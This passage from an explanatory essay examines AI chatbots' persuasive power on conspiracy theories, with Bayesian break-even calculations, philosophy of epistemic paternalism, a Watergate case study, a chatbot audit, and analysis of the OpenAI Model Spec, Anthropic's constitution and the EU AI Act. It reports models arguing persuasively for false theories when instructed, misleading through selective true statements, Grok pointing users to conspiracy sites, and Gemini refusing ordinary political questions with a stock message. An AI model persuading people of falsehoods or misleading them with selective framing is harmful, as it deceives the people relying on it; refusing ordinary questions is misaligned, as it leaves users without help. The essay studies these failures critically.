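Even that would only test whether a model's answers match the public record. MK Ultra is in models' training data because investigators exposed it in the 1970s. A language model trained in 1965 on newspapers and official statements would have had good grounds for dismissing the idea that the CIA was drugging people without their knowledge. Some theory that the public record gives good grounds for dismissing today may also be true.

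Truth sensitivity isn't sufficient for respectful influence. A hypnotist who implanted only true beliefs would be perfectly truth-sensitive but would still bypass people's judgement. But a persuader that lacks truth sensitivity is unreliable, however courteous its methods, because people can't tell from its success whether it is right.

### What is a convincing argument worth as evidence?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, makes this last point more exact:

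new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose your only evidence for a claim is that you found a chatbot's argument for it convincing. If the chatbot can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 60% of false ones, your odds that the claim is true should stay where they were. If it can do so for 60% of true claims but only 20% of false ones, your odds should triple, so if you began with even odds, you should now be 75% sure. The chatbot's success is evidence only in the second case, although it argues equally well for true claims in both.

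Costello, Pelrine and colleagues describe AI persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side". Their experiments don't measure the fraction directly, because nearly all the theories were false and only the side the model argued varied. But when GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for the wrong side as for the right one. If the same holds when the theory is true, the fraction is close to 1.

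Very large changes of mind are somewhat more informative. In the first bunking experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. If someone who moved that far had thought the model equally likely to be right or wrong, this ratio of about 2.3 would raise the chance that it was right from 50% to about 70%. But a person who started at 50 and moved 40 points is now about 90% sure, which, on these figures, is much more confidence than the model's persuasiveness justified.

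That example assumes that arguments against true theories are no more persuasive than arguments for false ones, an assumption nobody has tested. It also leaves out the content of the arguments. Someone who looks up the moon landing photographs and sees the rod along the top of the flag has evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot's skill.

Facts chosen by a one-sided persuader are weaker evidence than they seem, even after someone has checked them. A model with a vast store of information could probably find a few true and suggestive facts for either side. Such facts are strong evidence for a claim only when they would be hard to find if the claim were false, and a listener can seldom judge that without hearing the other side.

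### How often does the model have to be on the right side?

If a model can persuade in both directions, its overall effect depends on how often people use it for each. The calculation here is this reference's own illustration, based on averages from the bunking experiments. Let *D* be the average movement toward the truth, in points, when the model debunks, and *B* the average movement away from it when the model bunks. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which the model's instructions are to debunk. The average gain per conversation is:

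*qD* − (1 − *q*)*B*

The average gain is zero when *q*, the share of conversations that debunk, equals *B* / (*B* + *D*), where *D* is the average shift toward the truth in those conversations and *B* is the average shift away from it in the rest. For standard GPT-4o, *D* is 12.9 points and *B* is 11.9, so the gain reaches zero at 48%. If 70% of its conversations were debunking, the average gain would be 0.7 × 12.9 − 0.3 × 11.9, or about 5.5 points toward the truth. With an even split, it would be half a point.

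| Model | Toward truth when debunking (*D*) | Away from truth when bunking (*B*) | Share of debunking needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 53% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 48% |
| Truth-constrained GPT-4o | 10.98 | 4.55 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 53% |

GPT-5.2 has no break-even point, because it moved people toward the truth under either instruction.

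These percentages are uncertain. If we use the most and least favourable ends of the confidence intervals, the break-even share could be anywhere from 41% to 55% for standard GPT-4o, and from 16% to 43% for the truth-constrained version. The ranges for Claude and Gemini, calculated the same way, both include 50%, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of companies.

The truth constraint appears to make a large difference, since more than two-thirds of conversations could be bunking before the average effect became harmful. But that assumes everyone keeps the constraint. If honest operators kept it and dishonest ones used standard GPT-4o without it, *D* would be 10.98 and *B* would be 11.9. The break-even share would then be 52%, no better than with no constraint.

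The calculation also assumes that the theories are false. If a theory were true, the gains would count as losses and the losses as gains, and a model that refused to promote it and argued against it would mislead people every time. The participants were unsure at the start, so the figures may not apply to committed believers or firm sceptics. The formula also gives every point the same value and assumes that both kinds of change last equally long.

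### Skill, instructions and what people can check

GPT-4o's skill doesn't by itself make its influence good or bad. It could find relevant material on almost any theory and answer a person's particular reasons, which helped it argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Otherwise similar groups differed by about 25 points depending on whether the standard model was instructed to argue for or against a theory. Requiring accuracy reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by about 7 points. With GPT-5.2, OpenAI's training mattered more than the instruction to argue for a theory.

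Whether a model helps people or manipulates them depends mostly on its instructions and on constraints that the person giving them can't remove. A good record at debunking shows that a model can help people, but not that it would resist an order to mislead them. A company that wants credit for its model's debunking should also have to show what the model does when someone instructs it to mislead people.

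Participants mostly couldn't see what the model had invented or left out, so they had little means of telling beneficial influence from manipulation. But anyone can ask the same model to argue the opposite case. If the second argument is about as convincing as the first, the first argument's persuasiveness was weak evidence that its conclusion was true. If the model can produce only a feeble case, that is some reason to believe its original conclusion. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may only be following a rule about the subject.

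## Who should decide which beliefs an AI tries to correct?

The roughly two thousand people in Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and they chose which conspiracy theory to discuss. A company that told a popular chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories would have to decide itself which beliefs count as errors and whether to correct people who had come for something else.

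A chatbot that reaches more people also makes more mistakes. About 2% of the theories in the bunking experiments seemed to be true, so if ten million people brought a similar mix to a debunking chatbot, about 200,000 would hear a skilled argument against something true. Unlike human sceptics, who make different mistakes and argue with one another, every copy of a model is likely to be wrong about the same theory at the same time, leaving fewer people in a position to notice.

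### Correcting people without asking them

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with how people form beliefs, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991, and his main example was the courtroom. American judges often keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury because jurors tend to give it too much weight. Goldman thought this kind of control acceptable when it makes verdicts more accurate. He also saw it in many other places, including school curricula and the rules on misleading advertisements.

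Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij wrote a book-length defence of the practice in 2013. Part of the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone has biases that distort their judgement.
2. People notice these biases in others much more readily than in themselves.
3. They therefore see little need to correct their own thinking, even when someone offers them a good way of doing it.
4. So the only way to make people's beliefs more accurate is sometimes to interfere without waiting for them to ask.

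Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think this justifies every interference. The evidence has to make it highly likely that everyone affected will end up better informed than under the alternatives, and the interference must not conflict with other relevant reasons, such as moral ones.

Ahlstrom-Vij's standard applies to everyone, and on present evidence a debunking chatbot that sought people out would struggle to meet it. Belief fell on average in the 2024 research, but some visitors to the public DebunkBot site became more certain of their theory. Anyone whose theory was true would probably be worse off too.

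Courts also have protections that a chatbot lacks. Judges apply published rules of evidence, lawyers for both sides can contest a ruling, and a higher court can overturn it. A person talking to a chatbot usually can't see its instructions and has nobody to appeal to. But judges withhold evidence, while a debunking chatbot mostly adds arguments, which people can ignore. Whether an unrequested correction counts as interference probably depends on how hard it is to avoid.

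Emma Bullock objects that epistemic paternalists have to explain why making people's beliefs more accurate justifies interfering with them. If the reason is that accurate beliefs make people's lives go better, this is ordinary paternalism, and we should judge it as we would a ban on smoking. If accuracy is valuable in itself, it is hard to see why it should outweigh someone's wish to be left alone. The objection seems right about conspiracy theories, since the urgent reason to correct a parent's false belief about a vaccine is the child's health.

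Goldman also recognised that such control is only as good as the expertise behind it, and that it is hard to say who should identify the experts. This is even harder with conspiracy theories, because the alleged conspirators often include the people who would normally count as experts.

### Can anyone dismiss conspiracy theories as a class?

A company could avoid assessing conspiracy theories one by one if they deserved disbelief as a group. Philosophers call the view that they do "generalism". The opposing view, "particularism", is that each theory should be judged on its own evidence.

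Brian Keeley started much of the modern debate in 1999 by looking for a feature that marks out the conspiracy theories nobody should believe. He found none that would rule them all out in advance, but he argued that some become less credible with time. To explain why no proof has emerged, believers have to add more and more people to the plot, until they would have to distrust almost every institution they get information from.

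M R. X. Dentith defends particularism more firmly. People in power do conspire, so Dentith holds that we should not reject a theory just because it involves a conspiracy. Dentith has also criticised the practice of debunking. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) cite Dentith for the worry that corrections can show little understanding of a community's genuine concerns and so alienate the people they are meant for.

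Most of the theories that people name in these studies are false, and nobody has time to investigate every rumour. These are good reasons to start out sceptical, but they don't show which theories are true. The exceptions matter even if they are few, because the public has a strong interest in hearing about a real plot by powerful people.

Watergate is a good example. On 17 June 1972, police caught five men breaking into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. Suppose that in October someone had told a chatbot that Richard Nixon's White House was covering up its links to the burglary. The chatbot could have made a strong case against this using public information. A grand jury had indicted seven men, none of them a senior official. Nixon had told reporters that the FBI had conducted 1,500 interviews. He was far ahead in the polls and didn't need a burglary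 to win. The chatbot might have added that so many people could never have kept a cover-up secret.

Most of that was accurate, but the conclusion was wrong. In August 1974, Nixon released a tape, recorded six days after the break-in, on which he approved a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned within days. Martha Mitchell, whose husband had run Nixon's campaign, had told reporters about wrongdoing early on, and Nixon's allies had spread the claim that she was unwell. Psychologists later named the Martha Mitchell effect after her. It is the mistake of diagnosing someone's true but unlikely-sounding claim as a delusion.

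In October 1972, the *Washington Post* reported that FBI agents had tied the Watergate break-in to a wider campaign of political spying and sabotage. Even then, a chatbot could have answered fairly by saying that the allegation was serious and unproved, and that the evidence was mixed. A chatbot instructed to lower belief in the allegation would also have had to argue against it.

Keeley could reply that Watergate did come out, within about two years, because reporters, judges and members of Congress did their jobs. This supports his view that big plots are hard to hide. It also suggests that, roughly, a lack of evidence means more the longer people have looked. The lack of evidence for a faked moon landing after more than half a century means much more than the lack of proof, four months after the break-in, that Nixon was involved. A debunker therefore has the weakest grounds for confidence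 during breaking news, when the pressure to stop a rumour may be greatest.

The usual definitions make the problem easy to miss. FitzGerald and colleagues distinguish conspiracies, which authoritative evidence has confirmed, from conspiracy theories, which lack such evidence. By these definitions Watergate, their example of a conspiracy, was a conspiracy theory during at least part of Nixon's cover-up.

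### When a standard of truth falls into the wrong hands

If each theory needs its own verdict, someone has to decide it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), written before chatbots were in wide use, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One kind of institution would certify systems as truthful, and another would rule on challenged statements. Industry could set up this arrangement itself, or governments could require it by law.

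Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty because it is easier to check. An honest system says only what it believes, so an inspector would need to know its beliefs. To check truthfulness, the inspector only has to compare the system's statements with the facts. This is hard when claims are disputed, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that any mechanism for doing it would make errors.

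Their larger worry is that an official arbiter of truth would make those errors difficult to correct. Politicians could capture it and use it for propaganda or censorship. Or nobody would capture it, and it would simply go on enforcing what people had believed when they set it up. They suggest three safeguards:

- AI systems should be free to propose alternative views and theories, and people should encourage them to do so, as long as the systems remain truthful.
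- The bodies that rule on truth should not be strongly bound by their earlier rulings.
- Those who set the standards should take care that the standards don't spill over into norms and laws about what humans may say.

They also want the rules to aim at egregious untruths and leave room for reasonable disagreement.

These are sensible aims, and the Watergate case supports the first two. A chatbot that could truthfully describe White House involvement as possible would have been useful in 1972, and so would an arbiter willing to change its mind in 1973. But the safeguards are mostly instructions to the arbiter, and a government that had captured the arbiter could ignore them. Protection against capture also depends on who appoints the arbiter's members, who pays them, and whether people can take their questions to a rival.

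The proposal has one advantage over a debunking programme. Its arbiter can do less damage, because they would limit what an AI may assert but not choose which human beliefs to change. However, a standard applied statement by statement allows paltering (misleading people with true statements), as the truth-constrained bunking experiment showed.

### What commercial chatbots tell people

When FitzGerald and colleagues audited chatbots in November 2024, companies decided for themselves which beliefs their chatbots would correct, and outsiders had to infer the rules from the answers. The researchers asked scripted questions of seven chat systems: two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and xAI's Grok in its normal and "Fun" modes.

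They wrote as people casually curious about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and four were new, such as the claim that Democrats had created and steered Hurricane Milton. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

Most answers described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Perplexity did this most consistently and usually pointed people to reliable sources. Gemini often refused to answer, and it met 36 questions with a stock message that it couldn't help with elections and politics. Grok's Fun Mode did worst. It joked that there was "evidence of smoke" when asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election. Grok also recommended websites that promote the theory of an inside job to someone interested in the attacks of 11 September.

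Leading questions did not draw more agreement. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of their answers to leading questions and 73% of their answers to neutral ones. This is mildly reassuring if you fear that chatbots just tell people what they want to hear, but the researchers asked single questions, and a persistent user might draw more agreement.

The answers were much less consistent across topics. Chatbots were firmest about theories with a racist element and about well-known American controversies such as 11 September and Obama's birth certificate. They were less firm about the Kennedy assassination and recent events. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies are most careful about topics where a bad answer would cause a scandal. They couldn't see the companies' rules, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. If they are right, companies' fear of commercial embarrassment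 has had a large influence on which beliefs chatbots correct.

The audit also shows how hard it is to grade such answers. FitzGerald and colleagues counted an answer as potentially harmful if the chatbot took no firm position or presented several explanations side by side. All the chatbots did this with the Kennedy assassination. The researchers list the assassination conspiracy theory among the "comprehensively debunked" ones. But they also attribute the chatbots' hesitation to the "considerable number of genuinely open questions" about the case, and if those questions are open, some hesitation is correct.

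Their main recommendation has a similar problem. Blocking particular theories can't keep up with new ones, so they want chatbots to recognise conspiracist styles of questioning on any topic and respond with firm messages against conspiracy theories. This applies generalism to chatbot design. It would handle most rumours well, but in October 1972 it would have dismissed anyone who asked what the White House was hiding about Watergate. A chatbot that instead laid out the evidence, and how strong it was, would correct false theories without the risk of dismissing reasonable questions.

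The companies have since replaced or updated the models in the audit, and chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda when NPR and NewsGuard tested them in 2026. The audit didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

### Answering, correcting and campaigning

The chatbot from the 2024 study is already available to the public through the DebunkBot website. The paper proposes that search engines could also respond to conspiracy-related searches with accurate AI summaries that invite a reply, and that AI accounts on social media could answer people who share false theories. Rand has also suggested buying search advertisements that would appear when someone looks up a term such as "deep state". Google's sister company Jigsaw helped to place similar advertisements in the 2010s, beside searches linked to Islamic State, which led people to videos arguing against the group.

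These uses differ in who starts the conversation. Someone who visits DebunkBot or asks a chatbot about chemtrails has raised the subject, and the operator can't avoid taking some position. Even Gemini's stock refusal left people with an impression of the topic. The operator has to judge the evidence, and the person has asked it to. A good answer gives the best evidence on each side, explains how strongly it supports a conclusion, and lets the person decide whether to go on. An operator that instructs the chatbot to persuade goes beyond what the person asked for.

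Correcting people who haven't asked is harder to justify. If someone wants help with a speech for an uncle's birthday and says in passing that the moon landings were fake, a chatbot that broke off to argue would be tiresome, and the person would lose very little by staying wrong. But if a parent asks for a homemade remedy because they think doctors are hiding the danger of the standard treatment, most of us would want the chatbot to speak up. Bullock's point about wellbeing seems to lead to the right answer in both cases. Whether a chatbot corrects someone should depend on what they might do because of the belief, and one clear statement that they can ignore is usually enough.

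On X, users can tag Grok under someone else's post and ask whether it is true. The person who asks has consented to the answer, but the person whose post Grok corrects has not, and the correction is public. It may help onlookers more than it helps the poster, who now has a reputation to defend.

In a campaign, an organisation chooses a belief, looks for people who hold it, and judges its success by how many change their minds. Advertising aimed at believers is a mild version. People can ignore an advertisement, and if it openly invites them to argue with an AI that will try to change their minds, those who click know what they are agreeing to. But an advertiser who sees a search for "deep state" can't tell a believer from a student writing an essay. Whoever pays still chooses the belief to target, and a promoter of conspiracy theories can buy advertisements too.

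In a 2009 article on conspiracy theories, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule suggested that government agents might enter online groups, sometimes without identifying themselves, to raise doubts about the theories circulating there. They called this "cognitive infiltration". The proposal drew heavy criticism, and Watergate shows one reason why. The Nixon administration would have been the likely sponsor of a campaign against the theory that it was covering something up. Language models remove one practical obstacle to such a scheme, since it would no longer need thousands of patient agents.

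These differences matter more than finding a single body to decide which beliefs are false. AI companies will have to judge the evidence when people ask about a theory, so they should publish how they do it and let people compare their answers with a rival's. Corrections that nobody requested need a serious practical reason. A campaign to correct a belief should name its sponsor and publish the instructions it gives the AI. Nobody, including governments and AI companies, should run a campaign against a theory about themselves.

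### Would current rules allow the instruction to persuade?

Costello and colleagues ran their experiments before OpenAI first released its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024. Later versions would probably allow the researchers' instruction to persuade, because it came from a developer, OpenAI's term for anyone who builds on its models.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model that by default it could explain that a theory had no factual support, but should not "try to persuade the user". The model was also never to steer people in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and steering could include selective emphasis or hiding relevant facts. Most persuasion was fine if the user requested it. For example, if a user wrote that taxes are bad and asked the model to change their mind, the model was supposed to argue against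 that view.

Developers could also override the default of objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI noted that the person asking may not know about the instruction. The rule against agendas therefore applied to the model's own agenda but mostly not to the developer's. OpenAI was stricter within ChatGPT, where it did not want outside developers to introduce biases or omissions that could stop people from forming informed opinions.

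OpenAI's red lines, which apply to every use of its models, might still have ruled out a debunking chatbot. They prohibit targeted or large-scale manipulation and undermining human autonomy. A chatbot that answers one person's reasons is targeted, and a popular one is large-scale, so the question is whether its arguments amount to manipulation, a term OpenAI doesn't define there.

OpenAI also forbade content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, and developers could not lift the ban. It applied the ban even when a user asked to be persuaded. When a father of two asked the model to challenge his choice of candidate, the approved reply offered general arguments but declined "tailored political persuasion". The conversations in *Dialogues on Democracy* answered individual Republicans' claims about the 2020 election, and one version drew on their values without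 saying so. The ban's wording leaves open whether a belief about election fraud is a political view, which would bring those conversations close to what OpenAI prohibits, or a factual claim, to which the ban may not apply.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidance now rests on underlying values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". An instruction that aims only to make people stop believing something fits that value poorly.

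The new version probably still permits it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that the model can still take a side when asked. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the red lines unchanged. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse."

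That is close to the philosophers' complaint about epistemic paternalism, but the passage concerns people's wishes more than their beliefs. It is also a warning against the model acting on its own judgement, whereas in the 2024 study the researchers supplied the goal. It is unclear how much the value of human agency protects a user from a developer's goal. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows that a model doesn't always follow a developer's instruction.

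OpenAI writes the rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape" over AI controlled by a few. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules gives people something concrete to question and improve. This makes it easier for outsiders to object, and OpenAI has asked them to, but it can ignore their objections.

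Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, as more concerned with character. Anthropic wants Claude to change beliefs only through what it calls "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that a model that nudges everyone it talks to could affect society far more than one person could.

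Claude's constitution would allow it to argue against a false theory with good evidence, including at an operator's request. The constitution addresses paltering more directly than the other rules do, because it treats false impressions created through "technically true statements or selective framings" as deception. It accepts one-sided arguments when both parties understand that Claude is not giving its own view, as in a debate exercise. Participants in the 2024 study had no such understanding, so Claude would have to believe what it argued there, and it should resist the same instruction if the theory were true. The 2024 prompt made no exception for true theories. The constitution is less clear about how an operator's fixed goal fits with its calls for balance and for wariness about promoting views.

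Claude doesn't always behave this way. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released shortly after the constitution, was one of the models that raised belief in conspiracy theories in the bunking experiments.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques when certain conditions are met. The technique must aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

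The 2024 chatbot would almost certainly pass. Its arguments were mostly accurate, and although the researchers measured beliefs, there was no sign that anyone came to significant harm. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though a public service like DebunkBot might not qualify.

A chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories might also escape the ban. If it lied to parents about vaccines and their children fell ill, the case against it would be strong. But if it persuaded millions of people that the moon landings were fake, a regulator would have trouble identifying a distorted decision or a resulting harm. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require anyone to tell them what the AI is trying to make them believe.
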